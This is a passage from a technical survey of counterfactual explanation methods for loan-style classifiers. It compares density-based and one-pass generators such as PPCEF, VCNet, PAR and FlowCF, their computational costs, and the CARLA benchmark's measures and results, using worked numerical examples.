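Latent-space methods encourage plausibility indirectly, by returning only what a decoder can produce. Other generators change the features directly and use a density model to score how common each candidate is among real records, so the bank can set a minimum score. Some recent generators don't search at all. They are networks trained on many people's records that produce a counterfactual for each new applicant in a single pass.

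### Density as part of the problem

*DACE* (Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues, 2020) builds plausibility into the cost function of a mixed-integer program. One term is the Mahalanobis distance, which is smaller for changes that follow the correlations in the data. If income has a standard deviation of 1 among the loan applicants and the gap between income and savings has one of 0.3, the distance from (0, 0) is 0.67 to (0.67, 0.67) and 3.48 to (1, 0). The other term is the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares the density of the data around a point with the density around its neighbours. A value near 1 is normal, and a much larger one indicates an outlier.

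Artelt and Hammer proposed a stricter version in 2020, which looks for the nearest approved point x′ whose density among approved people, p(x′ | approved), is at least δ. They modelled the density as a mixture of bell curves, solved a separate problem for each curve and kept the nearest result. Wielopolski, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistically Plausible Counterfactual Explanations with Normalizing Flows*, object that someone has to choose the number of curves in advance and that such mixtures fit poorly when the data has many features. Their generator, PPCEF, keeps the constraint but models the density with a normalizing flow.

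### PPCEF and the normalizing flow

A normalizing flow is a chain of invertible functions that turns random draws z from a standard bell curve into points resembling real records. Because every function has an inverse, the flow can also convert a record x back to its z and compute its density exactly under the model:

log p(x | y) = log p(z) − Σₖ log |det ∂fₖ/∂zₖ₋₁|.

The first term measures how common z is. The second corrects for stretching, because density falls where the functions spread the draws over a larger area.

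Suppose borrowers who repaid their loans had an average income of 1.2, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and savings that differed from income by about 0.3. A one-step flow for this data is x₁ = 1.2 + 0.5z₁ and x₂ = x₁ + 0.3z₂. The flow multiplies areas by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so it multiplies densities by about 6.7. At the nearest boundary point, (0.8, 0.4), z is (−0.8, −1.33). The density of z there is 0.048, so the density of the point is 0.32. The density is 0.60 at (0.67, 0.67) and only 0.004 at (1, 0).

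PPCEF starts from the person's own data and follows the gradient to minimise

d(x, x′) + λ(ℓᵥ + ℓₚ), where

ℓᵥ = max(0.5 + ε − f(x′), 0) and ℓₚ = max(δ − p(x′ | approved), 0).

The validity penalty ℓᵥ is zero once the score passes 0.5 by a small margin ε, and the density penalty ℓₚ is zero once the density reaches δ. When both are zero, the loss depends only on distance. Wielopolski and colleagues also tried replacing ℓᵥ with the usual logarithmic loss, which keeps falling as the score rises, and the average summed change on law-school data rose from 0.37 to 0.97. They set λ to 100 because, with λ at 1, more than half of the counterfactuals were invalid on the two datasets they checked.

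They set δ to the median density of the training records. In the loan example, the median is 0.53, half the peak density, so (0.67, 0.67) passes and the other two points fail. The nearest point that meets both conditions is about (0.74, 0.52), which is only 1 per cent farther from the applicant than (0.8, 0.4).

(The printed ℓₚ uses the density itself. On the HELOC credit data, PPCEF's counterfactuals have an average log density of about 32, which corresponds to a density of around 10¹⁴ and would swamp the other terms. Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026), in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, use the same median threshold but compare log densities, which is the safer choice for anyone implementing the formula.)

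### How much PPCEF's results prove

Wielopolski and colleagues tested PPCEF on seven datasets with only numerical features. For logistic regression, at least 99 per cent of PPCEF's counterfactuals met the density threshold on every dataset, compared with 0 to 39 per cent for Wachter's method. PPCEF's summed changes were 1.4 to 3.5 times as large as those of whichever method stayed closest to the original inputs. With a neural network on HELOC, 92 per cent of PPCEF's counterfactuals were valid.

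PPCEF had an advantage in the density test, where its result was near-perfect, because the test uses the same constraint that PPCEF optimises, computed with the same flow. Artelt and Hammer's generator met the threshold at most 40 per cent of the time, but it was designed to meet a threshold under its own mixture model. The median is also a demanding threshold, since about half of all real records fall below it. On the law-school data, two competing methods scored 49 per cent, roughly what real records would score.

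Outlier measures that don't use the flow mostly support PPCEF. Its average LOF was between 1.01 and 1.12 on five datasets. On the other two, HELOC and an audit dataset, it was in the tens of millions, although a second outlier test rated the same counterfactuals as normal. These values probably come from a few counterfactuals whose nearest records are exact duplicates, which makes the density around those records almost infinite.

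PPCEF also did well in a later benchmark, *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), but two of the benchmark's authors had helped develop PPCEF.

### Learning the answer in advance

Like CARMA, an *amortised* generator does most of its computation in advance, by training a network until its output is good on average over many training records. For the loan classifier and summed absolute change, the ideal network would apply the same formula to every refused applicant, leaving savings unchanged and setting income just above 1 − x₂/2.

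Real networks only approximate such formulas, and a small error near the boundary leads to another refusal. A search can continue until it reaches a point classified as an approval, but a one-pass generator doesn't check its output, so the bank has to do that separately.

### VCNet trains the classifier and generator together

*VCNet* (Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues, 2022) combines a classifier with a conditional VAE, whose decoder receives the class probabilities as well as a latent code. The two parts share their first layers and train together on labelled records, with one loss for wrong predictions and another for poor reconstruction. Training uses no counterfactuals. To produce one, VCNet encodes the applicant's record, replaces the probabilities for "refused" with those for "approved", and decodes. The latent code should preserve the applicant's characteristics that are unrelated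 to the decision.

The decoder outputs a probability for each category, and VCNet picks the most likely one, so it can't return an applicant who is both salaried and self-employed. No term in the loss encourages changing fewer features. For two-class problems, VCNet also sets the decoder to generate a person whom the classifier would approve with complete confidence, which tends to produce larger changes than necessary.

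Guyomard and colleagues compared VCNet with CounterNet, an earlier network that also learns predictions and counterfactuals together. All of VCNet's counterfactuals were valid on four of the six datasets, and 96 and 92 per cent were valid on the other two. They were closer than CounterNet's to real examples of the new class on all six datasets, but farther from the original person on five. On the breast cancer data, VCNet's average summed change was 5.27, against 1.51 for CounterNet.

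VCNet works less well when added to an existing classifier. When Guyomard and colleagues trained the classifier first and the VAE afterwards, validity fell to between 38 and 84 per cent. The classifier was only slightly less accurate when trained jointly with the VAE than when trained alone. A journal version, *Generating Efficiently Realistic Counterfactual Explanations* (Guyomard, Fessant and colleagues, 2026), adds a variant that can hold immutable features fixed.

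### PAR looks for likely records

*PAR* (Sabu, S and Krishnan, 2026) treats recourse as a search for the most likely approved record that respects the person's constraints. It estimates likelihood with probabilistic circuits, which are networks of weighted sums and products that compute a record's exact probability under the model. One circuit is trained on approved people and another on refused people. PAR first divides each numerical feature into bins that hold equal shares of the data, so every feature becomes categorical and the advice gives ranges, such as an income between £44,000 and £48,000.

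The generator trains on records sampled from the circuits. It outputs a probability for each category of every changeable feature, and its loss combines several aims:

- The classifier should approve the result.
- The expected number of changes should stay within a budget, and features should keep their original values unless there is a reason to change them.
- The result should be likely among approved people and unlikely among refused people.

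Immutable features stay fixed because the generator doesn't output them, and masks block changes in forbidden directions. A short local search then undoes unnecessary changes and tries to repair counterfactuals that the classifier still doesn't assign to the desired class.

This local search raised the share of PAR's counterfactuals that were valid from 86 to 95 per cent across three datasets to 98 to 100 per cent. All of the counterfactuals respected the constraints. The main weakness was sparsity. On German credit data, PAR changed 6.9 features on average, or 3.6 after the local search, while LiCE, the exact method from *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks*, changed 1.2.

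This may be partly because PAR's network doesn't receive the current values of the features a person can change. It receives the immutable features, the record's likelihood among approved people, and a summary of how far away and how typical the nearest approved examples are. If one applicant has a good income and no savings and another has the reverse, these inputs can be identical, and the network then gives both the same category probabilities.

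PAR's reported likelihoods are higher than LiCE's on all three datasets, but the figures aren't comparable because Sabu and colleagues scored PAR with a circuit and a classifier built on the binned data, and the other methods with models of the original data. The term that steers the generator away from refused people seems to make the counterfactuals worse. Without it, they were more likely among approved people on all three datasets, and validity before local search was higher on two. Approved and refused people share many feature values, so steering away from refused people can mean avoiding values that are common in both groups.

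### FlowCF moves people towards approved neighbours

*Flow matching* trains a network to move points from one population to another. The training procedure pairs each starting point with an end point, picks a random position on the straight line between them, and adjusts the network to predict the whole move from start to end. Unlike a normalizing flow, the network doesn't have to be invertible.

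Panagiotou and Ntoutsi (2026), in *FlowCF*, use this to move refused people towards approved ones, in three stages of training:

1. Pair each refused person with their ten nearest approved neighbours and train the flow on those pairs. It predicts a change for each numerical feature and a new set of probabilities for each categorical one.
2. Freeze the flow and train a gate for each feature. A closed gate keeps the feature at exactly its original value.
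3. Freeze the gates and retrain the flow, so that the features still open achieve approval with smaller changes.

Suppose FlowCF uses only the two approved people nearest to A, the refused applicant in the FACE example. These are C at (0.8, 0.8) and E at (1.1, 0). Ignoring an extra term that rewards approval, the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, (0.95, 0.4). If the gate for savings then closes, the income change alone scores 0.475 and the bank refuses. The last stage has to increase that change, and because FlowCF uses the same hinge loss as DiCE, it pushes income toward about 1.5. The advice is now sparse, but a gap of 1.5 between income and savings is five standard deviations from the cluster of real applicants. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi report no measure of plausibility.

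FlowCF needs only the classifier's decisions. It trains a second network to imitate them, uses that network's gradients, and does not query the classifier when it generates counterfactuals. On average, 94 per cent of its counterfactuals were valid, with a low of 84 per cent on credit default data. *DiCoFlex* (2026), a one-pass generator based on a normalizing flow, reached 100 per cent in the same tests, but it could choose among up to 100 candidates per person.

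FlowCF's main claimed advantage is that it changed 29 per cent of numerical features, while DiCE, the best competitor, changed 89 per cent. The comparison is less one-sided when categorical features are also counted. The table shows the published shares multiplied by the number of features of each type.

| Dataset | Features | Changed by FlowCF (numerical + categorical) | Changed by DiCE (numerical + categorical) | Average numerical change, FlowCF | Average numerical change, DiCE |
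|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 12 | 1.0 + 3.9 | 3.1 + 0.1 | 0.05 | 2.64 |
| Bank marketing | 16 | 1.1 + 3.6 | 5.8 + 1.5 | 0.05 | 1.35 |
| Credit default | 23 | 3.0 + 2.5 | 12.6 + 1.6 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Lending Club | 12 | 4.0 + 1.6 | 6.9 + 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| MAGIC | 10 | 1.9 | 10.0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| HTRU2 | 8 | 3.2 | 8.0 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

On Adult, FlowCF changed more features in total than DiCE. Its numerical changes were much smaller than DiCE's mainly on datasets where it could also change categorical features. On MAGIC, which has no categorical features, the two methods' numerical changes were about the same size. These averages also leave out the people for whom FlowCF failed, who may well have needed the largest changes. DiCE's results look odd too, because it changed nearly every numerical feature here but about two features per person in the tests by Ignatiev and colleagues.

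The published evidence for VCNet, PAR and FlowCF comes from their developers' own comparisons.

### Typical of approved people, but not always approved

Density models describe the data, which the classifier may represent differently. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues object in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* that using a separate model to learn what is realistic takes that task away from the classifier. The explanation may then look plausible to people without reflecting what the classifier has learned.

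PAR's experiments give an idea of how far the two can diverge. When Sabu and colleagues removed the loss for validity and kept the ones for likelihood, 87 per cent of counterfactuals were still valid on Adult, but only 18 per cent on Give Me Some Credit and 5 per cent on German credit. (The terms that discourage changes were still active, so some counterfactuals probably stopped short of the typical approved records.)

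A particular person may be unable to reach even an approved, typical record. In the same study, FACE's counterfactuals on Adult were more likely than DiCE's, but only 57 per cent of them respected the rules about what a person can change. FACE can forbid changes that break these rules through a conditions function, so Sabu and colleagues presumably ran it without one.

A fixed minimum density can also exclude people with rare characteristics. Suppose the bank records a permanent disability that one approved applicant in a hundred has. If income and savings are distributed similarly with and without the disability, each record with the disability has about a hundredth of the density of the same record without it. A disabled applicant may then be unable to reach the median threshold at any level of income or savings. PPCEF has no immutable features, so it could meet the threshold with a counterfactual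 that removes the disability. C-CHVAE avoids the problem because it models the changeable features given the fixed ones.

### Densities depend on how the bank records its data

Suppose 60 per cent of approved applicants are salaried and 40 per cent are self-employed, so salaried work is the more common category. If the bank splits salaried work into ten equally common sectors, each holds only 6 per cent, and self-employment becomes the most common category. A generator that favours likely records could then start producing counterfactuals that change applicants to self-employed, even though the applicants themselves have not changed.

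PAR's bins have a similar effect on numbers. Each bin holds the same share of people, so an extremely high income looks no rarer than an average one. Normalizing flows have a different problem with categories, because all records in a category share exactly the same value and a continuous density can grow without limit at a single value. Furman and colleagues therefore add learned noise that spreads each category over a range of numbers before fitting the flow, so the score also depends on how well the noise model works.

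### When the classifier changes

If the bank raises its approval threshold from 0.5 to 0.6, the loan applicant needs an income of 1.2 instead of 1. A search that queries the new classifier reflects the change immediately, but a one-pass generator trained on the old rule keeps recommending 1.1 until someone retrains it. PPCEF's flow is trained on records and their real outcomes, so the bank can keep the flow and rerun the search with the new classifier, as long as the applicants haven't changed much.

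PAR also needs retraining when the set of immutable features changes, so it can't easily accommodate a single applicant who can't change jobs. FlowCF can close the gate for that feature on request, but if the gate was open during training, the other features may not change enough to compensate.

FlowCF is quick to retrain, since training it and producing 1,000 counterfactuals took under 35 seconds per dataset. The greater risk is that the bank may not notice that it needs retraining, because FlowCF never queries the classifier and so returns outdated advice without any sign of a problem.

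## How much computation each method needs

One-pass generators such as FlowCF do most of their computation in advance, while Wachter's method runs a new search for every person. To compare them, a bank has to separate the one-off computation, such as training a model or building a graph, from the computation needed for each person.

| Family | One-off cost | Cost per person | What drives the growth |
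|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search (Wachter, DiCE, CEM) | Almost none | Steps × restarts × one pass forwards and backwards through the classifier | Classifier size, failed searches |
| Random search (Growing Spheres) | None | Points per layer × layers × one classifier query | Number of features |
| Integer programs and logic solvers | Translating the classifier into constraints | Solver time, exponential in the worst case | Features, trees or network units |
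| Graph search (FACE) | Comparing every pair of records | One shortest path | Number of records |
| Latent search (REVISE, C-CHVAE) | Training a VAE | Steps or samples × one pass through decoder and classifier | Decoder size |
| Density penalty (PPCEF) | Training a flow | Steps × one pass through flow and classifier | Flow size |
| One-pass generators (VCNet, PAR, FlowCF) | Training the generator | One forward pass | Generator size |

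### What each search spends its time on

A backward pass through a network computes the slope for every feature at once and takes about as much computation as a few forward passes, so extra features slow gradient search only a little. The number of passes matters more. CEM runs nine searches of 1,000 steps, or 9,000 passes, per person, and Wachter's method repeats the whole loop over λ at every restart.

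Random search scales much worse with the number of features. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and Growing Spheres samples points at a radius 10 per cent beyond the nearest boundary point. With two features, about 14 per cent of those points lie past the boundary, but with 20, only about six in a billion do. The search then has to move farther out to find a counterfactual, so it uses more queries and returns a more distant one.

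The difficulty for solvers is the number of possible combinations. Ten permitted values for each of 20 features give 10²⁰ possible actions. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit is either on or off, so 20 units have about a million patterns and 96 units have about 8 × 10²⁸. Solvers usually rule out most combinations without checking each one, but this isn't guaranteed, and some of MACE's searches took hours on networks with only 20 hidden units. *Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of 27 generators, warns of "exponential scaling bottlenecks" on large datasets and deep models. The number of records matters only indirectly, because a forest trained on more data tends to grow more leaves.

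In latent search, the generative model can be far bigger than the classifier. The VAE in one of CARLA's example scripts has layers of 512 and 256 units, so with 20 features its decoder would have about 143,000 weights. The networks that CARLA explains have about 550 weights, so decoding would take nearly all the arithmetic in each search step.

### FACE's graph can outgrow a laptop

FACE's published procedure computes the distance between every pair of records, which is about a billion distances for the 45,222 records in the Adult income data. Kernel density estimation adds much more computation, since the density at each edge's midpoint is a sum over all the records.

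Finding a path takes comparatively little computation once the graph exists. Poyiadzi and colleagues give the worst-case time as O(E + V log V), so it grows at most in proportion to the number of edges E plus the number of records V times its logarithm. For the Adult dataset, this is about three million basic steps if each record has 50 neighbours, and a billion if every pair of records has an edge. A single run of Dijkstra's algorithm can stop at the first candidate answer it reaches, so the time doesn't have to grow with the number of candidates, as Poyiadzi and colleagues say it does.

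Memory is the tighter limit. A dense matrix stores a number for every pair of records, including pairs without an edge. At 8 bytes per number, the matrix takes about 16 GB for the 45,222 records in Adult and about 180 GB for the 150,000 in Give Me Some Credit. Pawelczyk and colleagues ran the CARLA benchmark on a laptop with 16 GB of memory.

Implementations therefore often use a sample of the records. A tenth of the rows needs a hundredth of the memory, or 1.8 GB for Give Me Some Credit. CARLA's FACE class has a "fraction" property, presumably for this purpose. Sampling produces worse counterfactuals, though. A random tenth leaves out the best available record nine times in ten, and someone with ten neighbours within reach has a 35 per cent chance of losing all of them. Poyiadzi and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and say that the bank can draw the sample at random or use a more sophisticated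 selection method.

(Storing only the edges that exist would also solve the memory problem. With 50 neighbours per record, Adult's graph fits in about 27 MB. The program still has to find those neighbours, and an ε-graph with a large ε can have far more edges.)

The edge weights in a stored graph depend on how hard each change is for a person, so people can share a graph only if they find each change as hard as the others do. An applicant who finds changing jobs twice as hard as other people do needs a new graph. When difficulty varies from person to person, the method must therefore build a graph for each person instead of reusing one.

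### CARLA's timings

The table gives CARLA's average seconds per counterfactual for neural networks. COMPAS is a dataset of criminal defendants with about 10,000 rows.

| Method | COMPAS | Adult | Give Me Some Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing Spheres | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| DiCE | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| AR-LIME | 0.06 | 1.59 | 0.55 |
| CEM | 0.89 | 1.10 | 0.97 |
| CEM with autoencoder | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
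| CLUE | 2.03 | 2.70 | 1.91 |
| REVISE | 6.06 | 8.33 | 4.56 |
| FACE, nearest neighbours | 0.44 | 4.31 | 15.87 |
| FACE, ε-graph | 0.45 | 4.36 | 19.44 |
| Wachter's method | 10.90 | 15.72 | 0.02 |

The average times for Wachter's method mostly reflect how often its search failed and how long the program let it run. It took 0.03 seconds on Adult with logistic regression, where it always succeeded. With the networks, it failed for half of the people on Adult and a third of those on COMPAS. If successful searches took a few hundredths of a second there too, each failure must have taken about 31 seconds on Adult and 32 on COMPAS. These times are so similar that the program probably gave up after a fixed time of about half a minute.

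FACE's running time depends on the data and hardly at all on the classifier, since it was almost identical for neural networks and logistic regression. Give Me Some Credit has 15 times as many rows as COMPAS, and FACE took 36 to 43 times as long on it. Comparing every pair of rows would have taken 225 times as long, so the program must have avoided some of that work.

The integer program of Ustun and colleagues took 10.49 seconds per person on Adult with logistic regression, or about 0.07 seconds for each of the 150 actions it computed per person. Pawelczyk and colleagues had it compute that many because its optimal action often failed to change the decision, and they then searched the 150 for one that worked.

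Among dependence-based methods, the three with generative models (CLUE, REVISE and CEM with an autoencoder) were the fastest on Give Me Some Credit. Pawelczyk and colleagues' claim that these three were the fastest does not hold on Adult, where REVISE took almost twice as long as FACE, or on COMPAS, where all three were slower than FACE.

Their reason is that training time "amortizes with more samples", but they report no training times. The *Benchmarking* example in CARLA's documentation trains C-CHVAE's autoencoder before creating the object that holds the timer, then reports an average of 1.52 seconds per person on Adult. That time probably excludes training, at least in that version of the library. If the same is true of the 2021 figures, the generative methods took longer in total than the table shows.

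### The same method at very different speeds

CARLA generates counterfactuals one person at a time. *ReLax* (Guo, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents a library that processes a whole dataset at once and compiles the search into faster code. On about 32,000 Adult records, a Wachter-type search took 1,890 seconds in CARLA and 4.67 seconds in ReLax on an ordinary processor. A graphics processor reduced the ReLax time only to 3.85 seconds, so nearly all of the 400-fold gain came from the software. This gain is larger than most of the differences between methods in CARLA's table. Batching helps a bank that explains a month's refusals overnight, but it does much less to speed up a single explanation for an applicant who is waiting.

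ReLax also ran eight generators on about 10 million US census records. Growing Spheres, the fastest method in CARLA, was the slowest here at 1,075 seconds, possibly because a batch can't finish until its most difficult case does. The Wachter-type search took 253 seconds, and C-CHVAE took 232. CounterNet and VAE-CF, which produce counterfactuals in one pass, took 1.7 and 5.7 seconds. These two times almost certainly exclude training.

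Recourse Bench reports the total time each method took to generate counterfactuals for up to 50 people. DiCE took between 241 and 349 seconds, or roughly 5 to 7 seconds per person. For networks trained on Adult and COMPAS, that is about 40 to 60 times as long as in CARLA. C-CHVAE was faster than in CARLA, taking less than a second for the whole group. Both benchmarks ran on laptop processors, so differences in settings and code probably account for most of the gap between their times.

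Ahmed and colleagues write that Wachter's method consistently finishes in under a second, but their tables show this only for linear classifiers. With networks, it took 40 seconds on COMPAS, 38 on credit data and 8 on Adult. The type of classifier mattered even more for PROBE, a gradient method that searches for advice with a safety margin. It took 16 to 29 seconds with linear classifiers and 313 to 764 with networks.

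Feature Tweak, run on forests of 100 trees with no depth limit, was by far the slowest method. It took 905 seconds on Boston Housing, a small dataset, and 40,757 seconds on credit data, or nearly 14 minutes per person. For every approving leaf, Feature Tweak tests a change on the entire forest, so its time grows with the number of leaves multiplied by the number of trees. At that rate, 10,000 refused applicants would take the laptop about three months.

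Furman and colleagues compare seven methods in detail in the CEL benchmark. C-CHVAE was the fastest, averaging 11.7 seconds, and CEGP, which steers the search towards a typical example of the wanted class, was the slowest at 474 seconds. They don't state in the main text whether these times cover one person or a whole test set, so the times are useful only for ranking the methods.

### When training pays for itself

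A method that needs training becomes cheaper overall once it has served enough people:

break-even number = training time / seconds saved per person.

Suppose REVISE's VAE takes ten minutes to train. On the Give Me Some Credit network, REVISE is 11.3 seconds faster per person than the nearest-neighbour version of FACE, so it makes up the training time after about 53 people. Counting the time to build FACE's graph would lower that number. On COMPAS, REVISE never makes up the training time, because FACE is also faster per person.

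The number of people needed before FlowCF saves time over a separate search for each person also depends on how the search is coded. FlowCF took under 35 seconds to train and produce 1,000 counterfactuals. A Wachter-type search in CARLA took 0.059 seconds per person, so FlowCF would match its total time after at most about 600 people. With the same search in ReLax, that number could be about 240,000. The times come from different machines, so these comparisons are rough.

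A one-pass generator needs retraining whenever the bank changes its classifier, so the count starts again. A bank that refuses 500 people a month and updates its classifier monthly might never reach 600, but it would lose only a few seconds of computing a month. A better reason to train in advance is to shorten each applicant's wait. Ahmed and colleagues argue that delay matters as much as the quality of the advice when a website gives instant feedback on a refused loan.

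### When the bank pays for each query

If another company owns the classifier and charges for each score, the number of queries can matter more than computing time. CARLA and Recourse Bench measure run time but not the number of queries. Ahmed and colleagues mention "high query counts" as a weakness of random and evolutionary search but give no figures.

We can estimate the counts from the methods' settings. The table assumes a price of £0.001 per score, 1,000 points in each layer or shell where the setting isn't specified, and a bank with Adult's 45,222 records. The searches are for the loan applicant with two features.

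| Method | Queries in advance | Queries per applicant | Price per applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing Spheres, original settings | 0 | About 9,000,000 | £9,000 |
| Growing Spheres, layers 0.02 wide as in CARLA | 0 | About 45,000 | £45 |
| AR-LIME, 5,000 samples and up to 150 checks | 0 | Up to 5,150 | £5.15 |
| C-CHVAE, three shells | 0 | 3,000 | £3 |
| FACE | 45,222 | 0 | £0 |
| FlowCF, with one check of the answer | 45,222 | 1 | £0.001 |

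FACE and FlowCF cost about £45 in advance, and the bank would have to pay that again whenever the other company changed its classifier. An evolutionary search such as MOC needs one query for each new candidate, so 100 generations of 50 candidates would cost £5.

When a service returns only scores, a gradient method has to estimate each slope by changing one feature at a time. With 20 features, that takes 21 queries per step, or 21,000 for a search of 1,000 steps.

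Remote access also adds a delay to each query. If the service takes 50 milliseconds per score and accepts one application at a time, 45,000 queries take more than 37 minutes. Growing Spheres averaged 0.01 seconds in CARLA because the classifier was on the same laptop.

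## What the CARLA benchmark measured and found

Before the 2021 CARLA comparison, researchers had mostly built their generators for particular datasets and software, which made published results hard to compare. Pawelczyk and colleagues measured run time, how large the recommended changes were, how many were unnecessary, whether they left immutable features unchanged, whether the classifier approved the result, and whether it also approved the most similar people.

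### Eleven variants, three datasets and two kinds of classifier

Six of the eleven variants treat features as independent: Wachter's method, DiCE, plain CEM, Growing Spheres, Actionable Recourse (AR, the integer program of Ustun and colleagues) and AR-LIME. The other five are CEM with an autoencoder, CLUE, REVISE and two versions of FACE, one with a nearest-neighbour graph and one with an ε-graph. The benchmark used AR for logistic regressions and AR-LIME for neural networks.

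The 2021 results don't include C-CHVAE or causal recourse. Both were added to the library later, and CARLA's documentation now lists them alongside CRUDS, FOCUS and Feature Tweak. Users of the causal method must first choose or write the equations that generate the data, as CARLA's *Causal Recourse* guide shows.

| Dataset | People | Wanted class | Share in wanted class | Immutable features | Accuracy, logistic regression | Accuracy, network |
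|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 45,222 | Income above $50,000 | 24% | Age, sex, race | 83% | 84% |
| COMPAS | About 10,000 | Not rated high risk | 65% | Age, sex, race | 84% | 85% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 150,000 | No financial distress | 93% | Age | 92% | 93% |

(The paper leaves age out of the COMPAS list in one place and includes it in another. One method averaged 2.14 violations per person there, which is possible only with at least three immutable features.)

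On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the network is right 93 per cent of the time, the same as a classifier that approved everyone. The network refuses some people, but its accuracy gives little reason to think it refuses the right ones.

Several of the methods can't handle features with more than two categories, so Pawelczyk and colleagues reduced each such feature to two, the most common value and everything else. Country of origin, for example, became "US" or "non-US". This made the comparison possible but left some of the advice vague. Someone told to move to a "non-private" job doesn't know whether to try self-employment or the civil service. The benchmark also can't test how well a method handles a choice among three or more categories.

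The networks had three hidden layers of 18, 9 and 3 neurons. DiCE needs two columns for a yes/no feature and FACE needs one, so Pawelczyk and colleagues trained a separate network for each format, with the same structure and settings. Two such networks can classify people near the decision boundary differently, so some small differences between methods may come from the networks they explained.

The CARLA researchers also tuned most of the methods, though not all by the same standard. For FACE's nearest-neighbour graph, they chose 50 neighbours to balance success rate against cost. For its ε-graph, they chose a radius of 0.25 to balance cost against yNN, one of the measures they then used to compare the methods. DiCE returned only one counterfactual per person, so the benchmark didn't test its main purpose, offering varied options. *Overlap Number of Balls Model-Agnostic CounterFactuals (ONB-MACF)*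 (2024) points out that CARLA's measures couldn't have assessed variety.

The CARLA paper describes its results as covering everyone with an unfavourable prediction, but Redelmeier, Jullum and colleagues (2021) report in *MCCE* that the results cover only 100 people. With a sample that small, a success rate of 28 per cent could easily be off by nine percentage points. Redelmeier and colleagues repeated the network tests on Adult and Give Me Some Credit with 1,000 people each, to compare the methods with their own generator, MCCE. Their figures are a useful check on the original ones.

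### How CARLA scores a counterfactual

The benchmark reports two costs, both divided by the number of features d:

c₀ = (1/d) × number of features changed, and c₁ = (1/d) Σⱼ |x′ⱼ − xⱼ|.

For the loan applicant, who starts at (0, 0), the counterfactual (1.1, 0) has a c₀ of 0.5 and a c₁ of 0.55.

*Constraint violation* is the number of immutable features that a counterfactual changes. Any change counts equally, so raising a 39-year-old's age by a month counts as much as raising it to 70.

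*Success rate* is the share of returned counterfactuals that are valid.

*yNN* compares the decision on each valid counterfactual with the decisions on its k nearest records:

yNN = 1 − (1/nk) Σᵢ Σⱼ |f_b(x′ᵢ) − f_b(xⱼ)|.

The first sum runs over the n valid counterfactuals and the second over the k neighbours of each. Pawelczyk and colleagues set k to 5. f_b is 1 if the classifier's score is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A counterfactual has a yNN of 0.8 if the classifier approves four of its five neighbours. The formula uses the classifier's predictions for those neighbours, not their real outcomes.

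*Redundancy* counts the changed features that could go back to their original values, one at a time, without losing the wanted decision:

redundancy = number of features j with x′ⱼ ≠ xⱼ and f_b(x′ with feature j reset) = 1.

Suppose a generator's counterfactual for the loan applicant is (1.2, 1.2). Resetting savings gives (1.2, 0), which scores 0.60, so the change in savings was redundant. Resetting income gives (0, 1.2), which scores 0.31, so the change in income was necessary. The count of redundant changes is therefore 1. At (0.8, 0.8) the count is 0, because resetting savings lowers the score to 0.40 and resetting income lowers it to 0.23.

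The redundancy count can exceed the number of changes the applicant could skip. At (2.1, 2.1), the applicant can reset either feature alone and still be approved, so redundancy is 2, but resetting both leads back to the original refusal. Pawelczyk and colleagues acknowledge that they don't check combinations.

(Redundancy can even exceed the number of changed features. In the Adult rerun by Redelmeier and colleagues, CLUE changed 7.43 features per person and had 7.81 redundant changes. The code for redundancy probably registers tiny differences that the code for c₀ ignores.)

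### No overall winner

The table gives the network results for Adult, followed by those for Give Me Some Credit. Redundancy and violations are averages per person.

| Method | yNN | Redundancy | Violations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LIME | 0.62 / 0.89 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.14 / 0.29 | 28% / 7% |
| CEM | 0.26 / 0.95 | 3.96 / 5.46 | 0.66 / 0.65 | 100% / 100% |
| DiCE | 0.71 / 0.90 | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.17 / 0.27 | 100% / 100% |
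| Growing Spheres | 0.30 / 0.40 | 3.77 / 6.64 | 0.09 / 0.17 | 100% / 100% |
| Wachter's method | 0.23 / 0.58 | 4.45 / 6.56 | 0.83 / 0.71 | 50% / 100% |
| CEM with autoencoder | 0.12 / 1.00 | 9.68 / 8.40 | 1.82 / 0.66 | 100% / 100% |
| CLUE | 0.82 / 1.00 | 8.05 / 9.39 | 1.28 / 0.90 | 100% / 93% |
| FACE, ε-graph | 0.65 / 0.99 | 5.19 / 8.06 | 1.45 / 0.99 | 99% / 100% |
| FACE, nearest neighbours | 0.60 / 0.98 | 5.11 / 9.00 | 1.41 / 0.98 | 100% / 100% |
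| REVISE | 0.20 / 1.00 | 8.65 / 9.50 | 1.33 / 0.97 | 100% / 100% |

Pawelczyk and colleagues concluded that no independence-based method beat all the others, and found mixed results for dependence-based methods too. AR, AR-LIME and DiCE changed the fewest features. AR-LIME made no redundant changes on the networks, but it rarely changed the decision. DiCE changed nearly as few features as AR-LIME and always changed the decision.

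CEM had the smallest c₁ of the independence-based methods. In the Adult rerun, its changes added up to only 0.11, on a scale where switching a category counts as 1, but they were spread over about five features, and about four of the five changes were redundant. DiCE changed 1.56 features by a total of 0.95. A person would probably prefer DiCE's shorter list, even though its c₁ is nearly nine times as large. CEM also didn't have the smallest c₁ on every dataset. In the Give Me Some Credit rerun, its changes added up to 0.38, while those from Growing Spheres added up to 0.19.

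Among the dependence-based methods, CLUE and REVISE changed the most features, as expected from their reconstruction errors. In the rerun on Give Me Some Credit, CLUE, REVISE, C-CHVAE and CRUDS each changed all ten features for nearly everyone. The pattern is weaker on COMPAS, where REVISE made 3.29 redundant changes per person on the network and the two versions of FACE made 3.71 and 3.83.

Redundancy isn't always a fault in a dependence-based method. The classifier doesn't need the change in savings in (1.2, 1.2), but without it the applicant would have a high income, average savings and few similar people in the data. Redelmeier and colleagues consider redundancy the least important of the measures because it ignores such relationships between features.

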